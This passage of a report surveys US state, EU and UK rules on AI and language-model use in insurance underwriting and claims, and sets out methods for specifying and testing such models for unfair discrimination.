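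This argument is weaker when the model's output includes information about the applicant that is not in the file. Suppose the file gives only a zip code, and the summary also includes the claim that the applicant "lives in a low-income area with limited access to care". That claim is about a particular consumer, comes from outside the file, and concerns location, so a cautious insurer should treat it as external consumer data.

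The insurer can catch many such additions by requiring a page reference for every statement in the summary and removing any statement without one. If the model gives more space to smoking for applicants with certain kinds of surname, however, every statement would still have its page reference, so the insurer can only find this by testing the model's behaviour.

For many large insurers the question makes little practical difference, because they already use credit-based scores or other listed data and have to maintain the framework anyway. It matters most to a company that believes it uses no such data. The Colorado Division of Insurance draft has such a company file an annual attestation instead, in which an officer must "unambiguously state" that the company uses no external consumer data in any insurance practice. An officer who doesn't know what the language model adds to its summaries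 should not sign that statement.

### Colorado's new AI law

Colorado also has a general AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) describes it as a narrower replacement for the state's 2024 AI act, which the legislature abandoned after two years of delays and a federal lawsuit. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the earlier act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining provisions mostly cover documentation, consumer notices, data correction and human review.

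The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision", and it expressly includes insurance underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims adjudication. It exempts tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review of administrative processing. It also exempts summaries when the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the outcome.

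Under that second exception, a plain chronology of the kitchen leak would probably fall outside the law. If the vendor has the system add the line "consistent with gradual seepage", the system has produced a classification, and the law may well cover the tool. Changing one line in a prompt could cause this, so an insurer should repeat the fifth step of the procedure whenever someone edits the output format.

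Many insurers may never need to decide whether a summary falls under the exception. Nixon Peabody's *Colorado Legislature Passes Bill to Repeal and Replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that insurers that comply with the 2021 insurance statute count as compliant with the new law for their insurance activities. Compliance is fairly clear for a life or car insurer with a full framework under Regulation 10-1-1. It is less clear for a home insurer, because the commissioner has not written rules for home insurance under the statute. A home insurer could argue that it complies by obeying the general prohibition, but preparing the notices too would be safer until someone in authority confirms that.

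The law also distinguishes developers from deployers, the businesses that use the technology. A company that modifies a general tool in a way that brings it under the law counts as a developer and must document the tool for others. The developer's duties apply to a vendor that tunes a model and sells it to insurers, but not to an insurer that adapts the same model only for its own use.

### New York

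The New York State Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. The letter sets out the regulator's expectations under existing law, so an insurer that discriminates unlawfully violates the state's Insurance Law rather than the letter. It applies to all insurers authorized to write insurance in New York, in every line, but covers only underwriting and pricing. Gaul and Potesky contrast this scope with that of the NAIC bulletin and Colorado's regulation, which both extend to claims.

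New York's letter applies to external consumer data and to AI systems separately. It defines AI systems as machines that perform functions "normally associated with human intelligence" and that supplement traditional underwriting or pricing, stand in for it, or identify lifestyle indicators. An insurer therefore can't avoid the letter by showing that its model processes only traditional documents, though that might work under Colorado's regulation. The insurer could argue that a summary of those documents only saves reading time and doesn't supplement underwriting, but this seems weak if underwriters rely on the summary without opening the file.

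The two states also define external data differently. New York expressly excludes motor vehicle reports, prescription drug data, criminal history searches and the records life insurers exchange through a company called MIB. Colorado's regulation has no such list of exceptions and names court records as an example of external data. The same vendor product could therefore count as containing external consumer data in Colorado but not in New York.

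New York expects an insurer to assess a system before using it, as well as correct it afterwards. The insurer has to document this work and understand the system well enough to explain it, even if a vendor built it and vouches for it.

New York's list of protected characteristics is broader in some ways than Colorado's. Besides race, sex and disability, its Insurance Law covers marital status, past lawful travel, and being a victim of domestic abuse or a living organ donor. Several of these are more likely to appear in a doctor's notes than in a rating table. A language model can mention a kidney donation at the top of its summary, whereas a pricing formula with no variable for organ donation cannot use that fact directly.

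### Texas and California

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) sets out expectations for every regulated company and the third parties that work with it. It was issued on 12 June, so it is missing from the NAIC's May list, which shows only a Texas bulletin from 2020. It rests on existing statutes, including one that prohibits insurers from refusing or limiting coverage because of race, religion, age, geographic location and other characteristics. As in Connecticut, the same standards apply regardless of the tools used to make a decision.

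The bulletin goes beyond the NAIC's approach by expecting a person to "review and agree with all decisions before action is taken" when a company uses AI to make a consequential decision. It defines neither AI nor a consequential decision. Read literally, it might require a person's agreement even for an automatic payment for spoiled food, if that counts as consequential. The regulator may well care more about refusals, but it did not limit the expectation to them.

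Texas law also reserves certain acts, such as investigating or adjusting losses, for licence holders. The bulletin lists this among the laws that companies must follow when they use AI. A model that extracts dates from a plumber's invoice is unlikely to be a problem. A model that investigates a leak and settles the claim on its own might be doing a licensed adjuster's work, although the bulletin doesn't say so. Separately, a Texas statute prohibits the use of AI to make adverse determinations in utilization review, in which reviewers decide whether health care is necessary.

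California issued Bulletin 2022-5 in June 2022, before most insurers had tried a language model. It addresses allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in marketing, rating, underwriting and claims, and reminds companies of their existing duties, which apply to language models as they do to any other tool. The state's current survey and its December workshop create no new duties either. According to Insurance Journal, the workshop's subjects will include insurers' responsibility for technology from outside vendors. Insurers in California should look for new guidance in 2027, but there is no draft yet.

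### Could federal law override the states?

An executive order of 11 December 2025 committed the federal government to opposing state AI laws. It criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name, saying that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. GLACIS (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI compliance services, describes the measures that followed: a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a White House proposal in March 2026.

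People who want a single national rule argue that companies can't build one product for fifty legal regimes, and that a few large states end up setting policy for the rest. The states reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws, so removing them would leave consumers without protection. Levy (2026) found in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the president's warning, states were increasingly passing AI laws while Congress had stalled.

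An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. Only Congress or a court can override (*pre-empt*) state law, and as of June 2026 neither had done so, according to GLACIS. Colorado's own legislature replaced the state's 2024 act.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also gives state insurance law special protection. Congress passed it after the Supreme Court held in 1944 that insurance is interstate commerce, which put the states' control over it in doubt. Under the act, a federal statute overrides a state law that regulates the business of insurance only if the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. If Congress passed a general ban on state AI laws without mentioning insurance, a court would have good reason to leave Colorado's 2021 insurance statute in place.

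The protection is probably weaker for Colorado's 2026 AI law, which covers schools, employers and landlords as well as insurers. Opponents could therefore argue that the state did not enact it to regulate the business of insurance. If that argument succeeded, an insurer might no longer have to follow the AI law but would still have to follow the insurance statute.

McCarran-Ferguson does not stop Congress from overriding the states' rules with a new statute that names insurance, nor does it block lawsuits claiming that a state rule violates free speech or another constitutional right. But Congress has not passed such a statute, so an insurer that stopped complying today because of the executive order would risk losing its licence.

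### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The duties include risk management, data quality controls, documentation and human oversight. An insurer that uses such a system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The high-risk list does not include home or car insurance, or claims handling by private insurers.

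These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act that year. The amendment delays them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Monitaur, which sells AI-governance software. Systems already in service by then are exempt from most of the duties until their design changes significantly. Developers replace language models often, so few insurers could rely on this exemption for long.

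A system on the high-risk list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their health. Summarising an applicant's medical file seems to be preparation, though a system that selects the facts most relevant to life expectancy comes close to evaluating the applicant's health. An insurer that relies on the exception must document its reasons.

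Under the act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a *provider*, which are much heavier than those of a user. This applies even if the company doesn't change the model's weights. An insurer that turns a general chatbot into a life-underwriting tool with only a prompt could therefore become its provider. Colorado, by contrast, would exempt the same insurer from the developer's duties if it kept the tool in-house.

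EIOPA issued an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems that are not high-risk, including those in home and car insurance. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new duties for insurers. It explains how supervisors should apply existing insurance law to AI, with attention to fairness, data, record-keeping, explanation and human oversight, in proportion to the risk. That law is binding. For example, the EU's directive on selling insurance requires companies to act honestly, fairly and in their customers' best interests. The opinion would cover a language model that summarises home claims in France.

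The ban on pricing by sex is older and applies to all these lines. A 2004 EU directive prohibited sex-based differences in premiums and benefits but let member states keep them where accurate data justified them. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception in 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to charge men and women who are otherwise alike the same premiums on new contracts. Women live longer on average, so for life insurance the ban contradicts actuarial fairness.

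The European Commission's guidelines still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if they are true risk factors in their own right. But a language model may infer an applicant's sex from a first name or a gynaecologist's letter, even if the insurer deletes the word "female" from the file. If the model's risk rating then depends on that inference, the insurer can hardly claim to be using a separate risk factor.

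The United Kingdom is outside the AI Act, and its insurers are subject mainly to general law. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 applies to both underwriting and claims. It lets insurers consider age, and disability where reliable information shows that it affects the risk, but it has no such exception for race. The ban on pricing by sex stayed in British law after Brexit. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and in 2025 the regulator said it did not plan to add rules for AI. These duties apply whatever technology a firm uses, so they cover language models. A British insurer that sells in the EU may also have to comply with the AI Act.

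The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Indirectly" means that a rule binds through the older law on which it rests.

| Rule | Binding? | Scope | Does it reach a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC Model Bulletin (24 states and DC) | Indirectly | All lines, all stages | Yes, if it makes or supports decisions |
| Colorado statute of 2021 | Yes | Most lines, any insurance practice | Yes |
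| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 | Yes | Life, car and health | Only with external consumer data |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Consequential decisions, including insurance | Yes, with exceptions for plain summaries |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | Indirectly | All lines, underwriting and pricing | Yes, with or without external data |
| Texas B-0003-26 | Indirectly | All regulated entities | Yes, though it does not define AI |
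| California Bulletin 2022-5 | Indirectly | Marketing, rating, underwriting and claims | Yes, like any other tool |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 December 2027 | Life and health risk assessment and pricing | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| EIOPA opinion of 2025 | Indirectly | Systems that are not high-risk | Yes |
| EU ban on pricing by sex | Yes, through national law | Premiums and benefits in all lines | Yes, like any other tool |

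### One summariser in Colorado, New York and Germany

Suppose a life insurer rents a general-purpose model and prompts it to condense each applicant's file into a two-page summary for an underwriter. The file contains the application, doctors' records and a prescription history. The summary makes no recommendation. One applicant is a 44-year-old woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure and donated a kidney to her brother. Her records include a genetic test that shows a raised risk of breast cancer.

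Colorado's statute forbids unfair discrimination against the applicant whatever tools the insurer uses. Whether Regulation 10-1-1 applies depends on the inputs. If the file holds only what she and her doctors supplied, the insurer can argue that it uses no external consumer data, provided that the summary adds nothing about her from outside the file. The prescription history weakens that argument if it comes from a commercial database, because Colorado has no exception for it. If the insurer buys credit-based scores for even some applicants, it must have the full framework and file an annual report by 1 December. The new AI law probably won't add much in January, because the tool only summarises and complying with the insurance statute counts as complying with the AI law too.

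New York's circular letter very likely applies, because the model supplements underwriting. The prescription history is not external data under the letter, but that doesn't exempt the model. The insurer should assess the model for unfair discrimination before using it on real applications. Living donors are a protected class in New York, so the insurer also needs to check whether the summary gives the applicant's kidney donation more prominence than her current kidney function justifies. If the insurer uses the summary to select applicants for a faster process without a medical examination, New York's rules on that process also apply, including notice within 15 days to people it does not select.

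If the insurer sells the same policy in Germany, the AI Act applies. The tool is on the Act's high-risk list because it assesses risk in life insurance. The insurer is probably its provider because it gave a general model this purpose. The insurer could claim the exception for preparatory work, but a summary that picks out facts about the applicant's health may well amount to profiling, which the exception does not cover. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, and EIOPA's opinion does not apply in the meantime because it excludes high-risk systems. Until then, the insurer is subject to general insurance supervision, data-protection law and Germany's equality act, which permits differences by age or disability only on recognised actuarial principles.

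Germany also restricts what the underwriter may use. The applicant's sex must not affect her premium, although most US states let life insurers price by sex. German law also bars life insurers from asking for or using earlier genetic test results unless the policy pays more than €300,000 or an annuity of more than €30,000 a year. For a smaller policy, the summary has to leave out the test result, however relevant it is to the risk. The main US federal law on genetic discrimination covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance, so in Colorado and New York the insurer has to check state law.

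The insurer therefore needs at least three versions of the prompt, and would need three sets of instructions if it hired people to compare summaries for preference tuning. An American underwriter has sound actuarial reasons to prefer a summary that mentions the applicant's sex and her genetic test in the first paragraph. If the company tuned one model for all three markets on such preferences, it would train the model to highlight information that its German underwriters are not allowed to use to set her premium.

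## Turning the legal standards into measurable requirements

"Do not unfairly discriminate" is too vague to test a model against, because two testers could measure different things and reach opposite verdicts. A testable requirement must specify whose outcomes to compare, which outcome to measure, which differences between cases to control for, how large a remaining gap to tolerate, and who accepted that limit.

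Most disputes about fairness in insurance are about which differences between people to take into account. Actuaries have worked this out most precisely for prices. The same reasoning also shows what an insurer can and can't require of a language model that only reads files and doesn't set prices.

### Three prices for the same policy

Let Y be the cost of a customer's claims over a year, x the facts the insurer may use, such as territory, and d a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. E[Y | x, d] is the expected cost for customers who share the same x and d. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define three prices:

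- The *best-estimate price* uses everything: μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d].
- The *unawareness price* leaves out the protected characteristic: μ(x) = E[Y | x].
- The *discrimination-free price* averages the best-estimate prices over the groups: h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d). The sum runs over the groups, and P(d) is each group's share of all customers.

The unawareness price is also an average of best-estimate prices, but with different weights: μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x). The weight P(d | x) is group d's share of customers with the same x. If most people at an address belong to one ethnic group, the price there therefore moves towards that group's costs, even if the insurer never records ethnicity.

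Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers in two territories. Group 1 makes up 20% of the customers in territory A and 80% in territory B, so it makes up half of all customers.

| | Territory A | Territory B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Expected cost, group 1 | 600 | 800 |
| Unawareness price | 440 | 760 |
| Discrimination-free price | 500 | 700 |

In territory A, the unawareness price is 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440. The discrimination-free price uses the shares in the whole portfolio, which gives 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500.

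Living in B rather than A adds 200 to the expected cost of a customer in either group. The unawareness price is 320 higher in B, and the extra 120 comes from the different mix of groups there. The discrimination-free price is 200 higher.

The groups still pay different premiums on average. Under the unawareness price, group 0 pays 0.8 × 440 + 0.2 × 760 = 504 and group 1 pays 696, a gap of 192. Under the discrimination-free price, they pay 540 and 660, a gap of 120. This gap of 120 is the real 200 difference between territories multiplied by the 60-point difference in the share of each group living in B. To remove it, the insurer would have to stop charging more in B, for example by charging everyone 600.

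Proxy effects of this kind also appear in real data. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) reports a study of a motor insurance portfolio in which standard pricing models would have charged young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would have paid if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices.

### Which legal standards each price meets

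| Price | Matches expected cost | Disparate treatment | Proxy discrimination | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | Yes, for each group in each territory | Fails | Uses group directly | Open, gap of 320 |
| Unawareness | Yes, for each territory as a whole | Passes | Fails | Open, gap of 192 |
| Discrimination-free | Only across the whole portfolio | Passes | Passes | Open, gap of 120 |
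| Flat 600 | Only across the whole portfolio | Passes | Passes | No gap in average premiums |

"Open" means the gap alone doesn't settle the matter. An insurer that charges the discrimination-free price can defend the gap of 120 by pointing to the higher costs in B. If it charged the unawareness price, it would also have to defend a surcharge that exists only because of who lives in B.

The discrimination-free price also has a legal weakness. Customers in A pay 500 and have average claims of 440, while customers in B pay 700 and have average claims of 760. A state actuary who compares each territory's premiums with its claims might conclude that the rates don't reflect the differences in expected losses. Lindholm and colleagues don't claim that their definitions match the law of any jurisdiction. They also point out that the legal definition of indirect discrimination may require a systematic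 disadvantage to a protected group as well as the use of a proxy, so their adjustment may be legally unnecessary where there is no such disadvantage.

To calculate μ(x, d), an insurer also needs to know d for at least a good sample of its customers. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) reports that most US states ban insurers from collecting information such as race. These bans make disparate treatment harder, but they also prevent insurers from measuring proxy effects directly.

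The adjusted prices may also fail to cover the claims. In a health insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues, women have more claims than men, and most smokers are women. The discrimination-free price covers only 110.77 of the 112 in expected claims. Raising the weight on women from their actual share of 44.8% to 48.3% closes the shortfall. The territory example has no shortfall because belonging to group 1 adds the same 200 in both places.

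Removing a proxy effect can widen the gap between groups. If the group difference is reversed, so that group 1 costs 200 less than group 0 in each territory (400 against 600 in A, and 600 against 800 in B), the unawareness prices become 560 and 640, and group 1 pays 48 more on average. The discrimination-free prices are still 500 and 700, which widens the gap to 120 because the proxy effect had offset part of the territory's effect. A requirement to "remove proxies" can therefore conflict with a requirement to "reduce the gap", and an insurer that writes both has to say which takes priority.

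### Risk-based prices and the case against proxies

The actuarial case for the unawareness price is that charging each policyholder μ(x) makes premium income equal to expected claims on average, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing*. This also holds within each territory, so no competitor can profitably undercut the price using the same facts. An insurer that charged 500 in A would lose customers there to a rival charging 440, just as an insurer charging a flat price loses the owners of masonry houses. A rule that bound every insurer would weaken this argument, though people in A might still buy less cover.

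Prince and Schwarcz make the strongest legal case against proxies. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because it signals a family history of cancer, so the insurer is proxy discriminating by genetics. It probably isn't proxy discriminating by race, even if Black applicants pay more, because membership would predict claims just as well after controlling for race.

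Their main claim is that such proxies are close to inevitable. If a banned characteristic predicts cost in a way that no permitted fact captures directly, a model trained to predict cost will reconstruct it from the remaining data. If a legislator bans the obvious proxy, the model shifts to a less obvious one, such as shopping patterns or the language of social media posts. They argue that disparate impact liability doesn't help much, because the insurer can show that the proxy serves a legitimate business aim by predicting claims. They add that state insurance laws didn't provide for such liability anyway.

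One of Prince and Schwarcz's remedies is to allow only factors that a regulator has approved, though they accept that this would leave so few variables that AI would be almost useless for pricing. Under the Affordable Care Act, for example, US health insurers may vary premiums only by the number of people covered, area, age and smoking.

Later work offers less drastic answers. Lindholm and colleagues would keep a factor such as diabetes, which predicts health costs in its own right, and remove only the predictive power that comes from its correlation with ethnicity. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on "permissible proxy power" as courts learn more. Both approaches reduce accuracy. But the 120 in the territory example comes from the residents' group rather than from anything about the territory, so it is hard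 to argue that risk-based pricing needs to use that factor at full strength.

The proxy argument is more pressing for language models. The discrimination-free formula requires x and d in separate columns, so that one can be varied while the other is held fixed, but an application file doesn't separate them.

### Approval rates, error rates and calibration

Decisions to accept or refuse applicants need other measures. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) discusses three common criteria for comparing groups. Researchers developed these criteria mostly for yes-or-no outcomes. Let R = 1 if the insurer accepts an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant later has a large loss, and S be the model's estimate of the chance of that loss.

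- *Equal approval rates* (demographic parity): P(R = 1 | d = 0) = P(R = 1 | d = 1).
- *Equal error rates* (equalised odds): P(R = 1 | Y = y, d = 0) = P(R = 1 | Y = y, d = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1. Applicants who will have a loss have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and so do applicants who won't.
- *Calibration within groups* (closely related to predictive parity): P(Y = 1 | S = s, d) = s, for every score s and both groups. Among applicants with a score of 10%, one in ten has a loss, whichever group they belong to.

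These criteria conflict when the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of people who will have a loss. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 100 in group 0 and 200 in group 1 will have a loss. If the model refuses 80% of the applicants who will have a loss and 10% of those who won't, error rates are equal across the groups. But it refuses 80 + 90 = 170 people in group 0 and 160 + 80 = 240 in group 1, so approval rates are 83% and 76%. The share of refused applicants who would have had a loss also differs, at 47% in group 0 and 67% in group 1.

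The insurer could equalise approvals by accepting 70 more people from group 1, but the error rates would then differ. A perfect model would make no errors in either group but would still approve 90% of one and 80% of the other. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) cites proofs that no system can meet several of these criteria together unless base rates are equal. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but somebody still has to choose which criterion to apply.

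Calibration within groups poses a different problem because it can require disparate treatment. In the territory example, customers who pay the unawareness price of 440 cost the insurer 400 or 600 depending on their group, so that price is not calibrated within groups. The only price in the table that is calibrated within groups is the best-estimate price, which uses the protected characteristic.

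In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) constructed a case in which the protected characteristic adds no information about claims once the permitted facts are known. The natural price in this case has no proxy effect, yet it violates all three criteria. The researchers also object that equal average treatment might require one company to drop a factor that its competitor could keep, only because the two companies have different customers.

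The choice is easier for a model that extracts facts. The file records whether the owner replaced the pipes in 2015, so the correct answer doesn't depend on future losses. Suppose everyone in the comparison has new pipes, but the model wrongly reports "original plumbing" in 2% of group 0's files and 6% of group 1's. If original plumbing adds $200 to the premium, group 0 overpays by $4 on average and group 1 by $12. No actuarial argument supports that difference. The sensible requirement is a low error rate in every group, with a limit on the difference between groups.

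### Choosing the comparison and the tolerance

Colorado's 2023 draft testing rule for life underwriting, which the state never finalised, has the clearest official numbers. As Huang and Hooker describe it, the draft treats a statistically significant racial gap as acceptable if it is below 5 percentage points for approval rates or 5% of the average premium for prices. In the territory example, the price gap would have to be below 30, and the gap under the discrimination-free price would be far larger.

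But a tester who compares only people in the same territory will find no gap, because everyone in A pays 500 and everyone in B pays 700. The unawareness price passes this comparison even though it contains the proxy effect. Whoever decides which factors count as legitimate therefore largely determines the test's result.

Regulators and insurers disagree about this choice. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), Colorado's draft emphasises disparities in outcomes, while a proposal from the life insurers' trade association would test only for disparities beyond those already in the model's output. Huang and Hooker found that New York's proposed guidance left insurers to choose between measuring raw gaps and measuring gaps after controlling for risk.

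An insurer should report both gaps and test the suspect factor separately. In the example, claims differ between the territories by 320 before controlling for group and by 200 after, so 37.5% of the territory effect is due to group membership. The comparison has to use claims because the unawareness premium depends only on territory and would differ by 320 either way. There is no settled limit for this share, though Huang and Hooker use 10% for a similar measure, which they describe as their own judgement.

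Their results for real car insurance quotes show how much a tolerance can matter. They set it at 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year, and all 34 Illinois insurers exceeded it. Quotes were $34 to $158 higher in zip codes with mostly minority residents than in white zip codes of comparable risk. But the quotes were for a single driver profile, and the study controlled only for a state measure of risk and for being in Chicago. Insurers had already objected that this measure was a poor substitute for their own risk models, so some of the gap may reflect costs the study didn't measure.

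Huang and Hooker also reverse the usual burden of proof. A model passes only if the data show that the gap is within the tolerance. If the sample is too small to tell, the verdict is "insufficient information". Otherwise, an insurer with few customers in some groups could pass simply because it had little data on them.

### Claims handling has a different standard

Risk classification ends when the insurer sells the policy. The owner of the old house has already paid a premium that reflects the pipes and the territory. When water appears under the kitchen floor, the adjuster has to find out what happened, whether the policy covers it and what the repair costs. None of these questions depends on whether people like the owner tend to have expensive claims.

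Let c stand for the facts of the loss and the terms of the policy, and r(c, d) for the decision. The requirement is

r(c, 0) = r(c, 1), for every c.

This requirement applies to each claim, not to an average. If two owners have the same policy, the same burst pipe, an $8,000 repair and a $1,000 deductible, both should receive $7,000. The address can affect the payment if plumbers charge more for the repair in one district, but it can't be a reason to treat a sudden leak as gradual.

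Some facts that would help an insurer predict its costs do not belong in c. A model might learn from old files that claimants who write in imperfect English accept lower offers, or that people in some districts rarely appeal. An actuary could at least argue about such a correlation in pricing, but using it in claims means paying less than the policy promises to people who are less likely to object.

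An insurer can handle claims consistently and still deny one group's claims more often than another's. Suppose that 10% of water claims in territory A and 30% in territory B come from gradual leaks, which the policy excludes, and that both groups file claims at the same rate. With the populations from the earlier example, a perfectly consistent insurer would deny 14% of group 0's claims and 26% of group 1's. The 12-point gap may be a good reason to reconsider the exclusion, but an insurer that tuned its model to close the gap would have to pay excluded claims or deny covered ones.

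The better measure is the rate of wrongful denials, P(deny | covered, d), which should be low and nearly equal across groups. This measure largely avoids the base-rate conflict, because a careful reviewer can usually establish from the claim and the contract whether the claim is covered. Past decisions are a poor guide to coverage because, if adjusters used to believe one group's accounts less often, the old files will record some covered claims as correctly denied. The insurer needs experienced adjusters to decide a sample of those claims again, without seeing names or the earlier outcomes.

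A model can also harm a claimant without denying the claim, by recommending a lower payment, more documents or a fraud investigation that delays payment for weeks. Fraud scores are predictions, so the problem of base rates applies to claims too. If an insurer refers more people from one group for investigation because the group's past referral rate was high, it judges an honest claimant by other people's claims.

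At the NAIC's August meeting, Imsirovic said a claims tool that begins as an operational matter becomes a regulatory one if it treats consumers inconsistently. Under the NAIC draft, examiners would ask how an insurer checks each high-risk model against the laws on unfair claims settlement.

### A specification for a claims-recommendation model

The following example is for a model that recommends decisions on home water-damage claims in Colorado. The numerical limits are illustrative.

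| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | Recommend payment, denial or further investigation to a staff adjuster, who decides |
| Protected groups | Race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and gender expression |
| Permitted inputs | Policy wording, the owner's account, photographs, plumber's note, repair estimate, earlier repairs to the same pipes |
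| Excluded inputs | Name, occupation, credit data, and the address except for local repair costs and weather |
| Consistency | When only a signal of group membership changes, the recommendation changes no more often than when the same file runs twice |
| Wrongful denials | At most 2% of covered claims in each group, and at most 1 percentage point between groups |
| Amounts | Average recommended payment, as a share of the amount due, within 2 percentage points across groups |
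| Verdict | Pass, fail or insufficient information |
| Trade-off accepted by | The head of claims, by name, after written advice from the legal and actuarial teams |

The protected groups come from Colorado's 2021 statute, and another state would need its own list. The insurer won't know most of these characteristics for real claimants, so it will need constructed test files for some and inferred data for others.

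Excluding a name from the inputs doesn't remove every signal of group membership, because the owner's account may mention a mosque or a wheelchair. The wheelchair may be relevant if the water damaged it. The consistency requirement is meant to catch the signals that remain. It refers to repeated runs because a language model, unlike a pricing formula, can give different answers to the same file.

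The limit on wrongful denials is much tighter than the 5 points in Colorado's draft because differences in risk can explain part of an underwriting gap, but they can't explain a gap in wrongful denials. The tolerance is above zero only to allow for measurement error, so if an adjuster confirms that a claimant's religion changed a recommendation, the insurer has to correct that case even if the model passes overall.

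The head of claims has to choose how cautious the model should be about recommending denial. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 claims are covered and the other 2,000 are excluded. At one setting, the model recommends denying 4% of covered claims and paying 5% of excluded ones. At a more cautious setting, the rates are 2% and 9%. The change prevents 160 wrongful recommendations to deny but leads to 80 more wrongful recommendations to pay. If adjusters followed every recommendation, at $7,000 a claim, the company would pay policyholders another $1.12 million that it owes them and $560,000 that it doesn't.

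Only the cautious setting meets the 2% limit, so the head of claims accepts the $560,000 by signing the specification. A vendor's engineer who adjusted the setting to improve overall accuracy would be making the same decision without the authority to do so. The NAIC's draft form for high-risk models has fields for the version, the limitations and the date of the last test, but none for the fairness threshold or the person who approved it. The insurer should record both, and have the head of claims sign again when the model or the threshold changes.

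## Testing a language model for unfair discrimination

The specification for the water-damage model limits how often a signal of group membership may change a recommendation, which a paired test checks, and how often the model may recommend denying a covered claim, which an outcome test checks. The insurer should build both tests before anyone tunes the model. Without results for the untuned model, nobody can tell whether tuning helped, and people who write a test after seeing the tuned model's output may unintentionally write one that it passes. The test files must also stay out of the tuning examples, because a model can do well on files it has already seen without treating new claimants any better.

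### Building the paired test

The tester takes a claim file and writes a second version that differs in one signal. For a leak under a kitchen floor, six kinds of signal are worth trying:

- *Name.* Use several names for each group, because a single name can also suggest an age or a social class.
- *Address.* Choose a second address with the same repair costs and weather, which the specification lets the model consider.
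- *Dialect.* Have a native speaker rewrite the owner's account. In African American English, "it been leaking" can mean that the leak began long ago, which would change the most important fact in the claim.
- *Language.* Submit the account in Spanish as well as English, and have a second translator check that the facts match.
- *Disability.* Mention a wheelchair that the water didn't touch.
- *Household.* A man's account can mention "my wife" in one version and "my husband" in the other.

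The plumber's note, the dates, the photographs and the repair estimate stay the same. Under the specification, a filter removes names and most address details before the model processes a file. The insurer should run the test with and without the filter, because filters miss details such as a surname in the plumber's email.

The tester also needs a version with a harmless edit, such as a different invoice number. Language models sometimes react to trivial changes, so the effect of a new name is suspicious only if it is larger than the effect of a new invoice number.

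The tester has to run each version of the file many times. Suppose the model recommends denial in 30% of runs on a particular file, whatever the owner's name. If the tester runs two versions once each, the recommendations will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and the name will seem to matter when it doesn't. Repeated runs also show how often the model's recommendation changes between runs of an identical file, which is the benchmark in the specification. If recommendations differ 3% of the time between two runs of one file and 8% of the time between two runs with different names, the name accounts for about 5 percentage points.

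Decisions are the easiest output to compare, but comparing only decisions can miss differences in payment. If the recommended payment falls from $7,000 to $6,600, the decision is the same but the claimant is underpaid by 6%. Tone also matters when an adjuster relies on the text. "The owner heard a loud bang" and "the owner claims to have heard a loud bang" report the same evidence, but the second invites doubt. Experienced adjusters can rate pairs of summaries for such wording without being told which signal changed.

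A paired test needs fairly few files because it compares each file with itself. If a changed name turns payment into denial in 7% of files and denial into payment in 2%, about 280 files give an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference at the 5% significance level. Each file has eight versions (the original, one for each of the six signals, and one with the harmless edit), so running each version ten times produces 22,400 outputs. Extra runs cannot replace extra files, because even a thousand runs on one file reveal little about how the model treats others. Testing six signals also creates a roughly one in four chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so the tester should confirm any finding on fresh files.

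### Choosing claims where the answer is open

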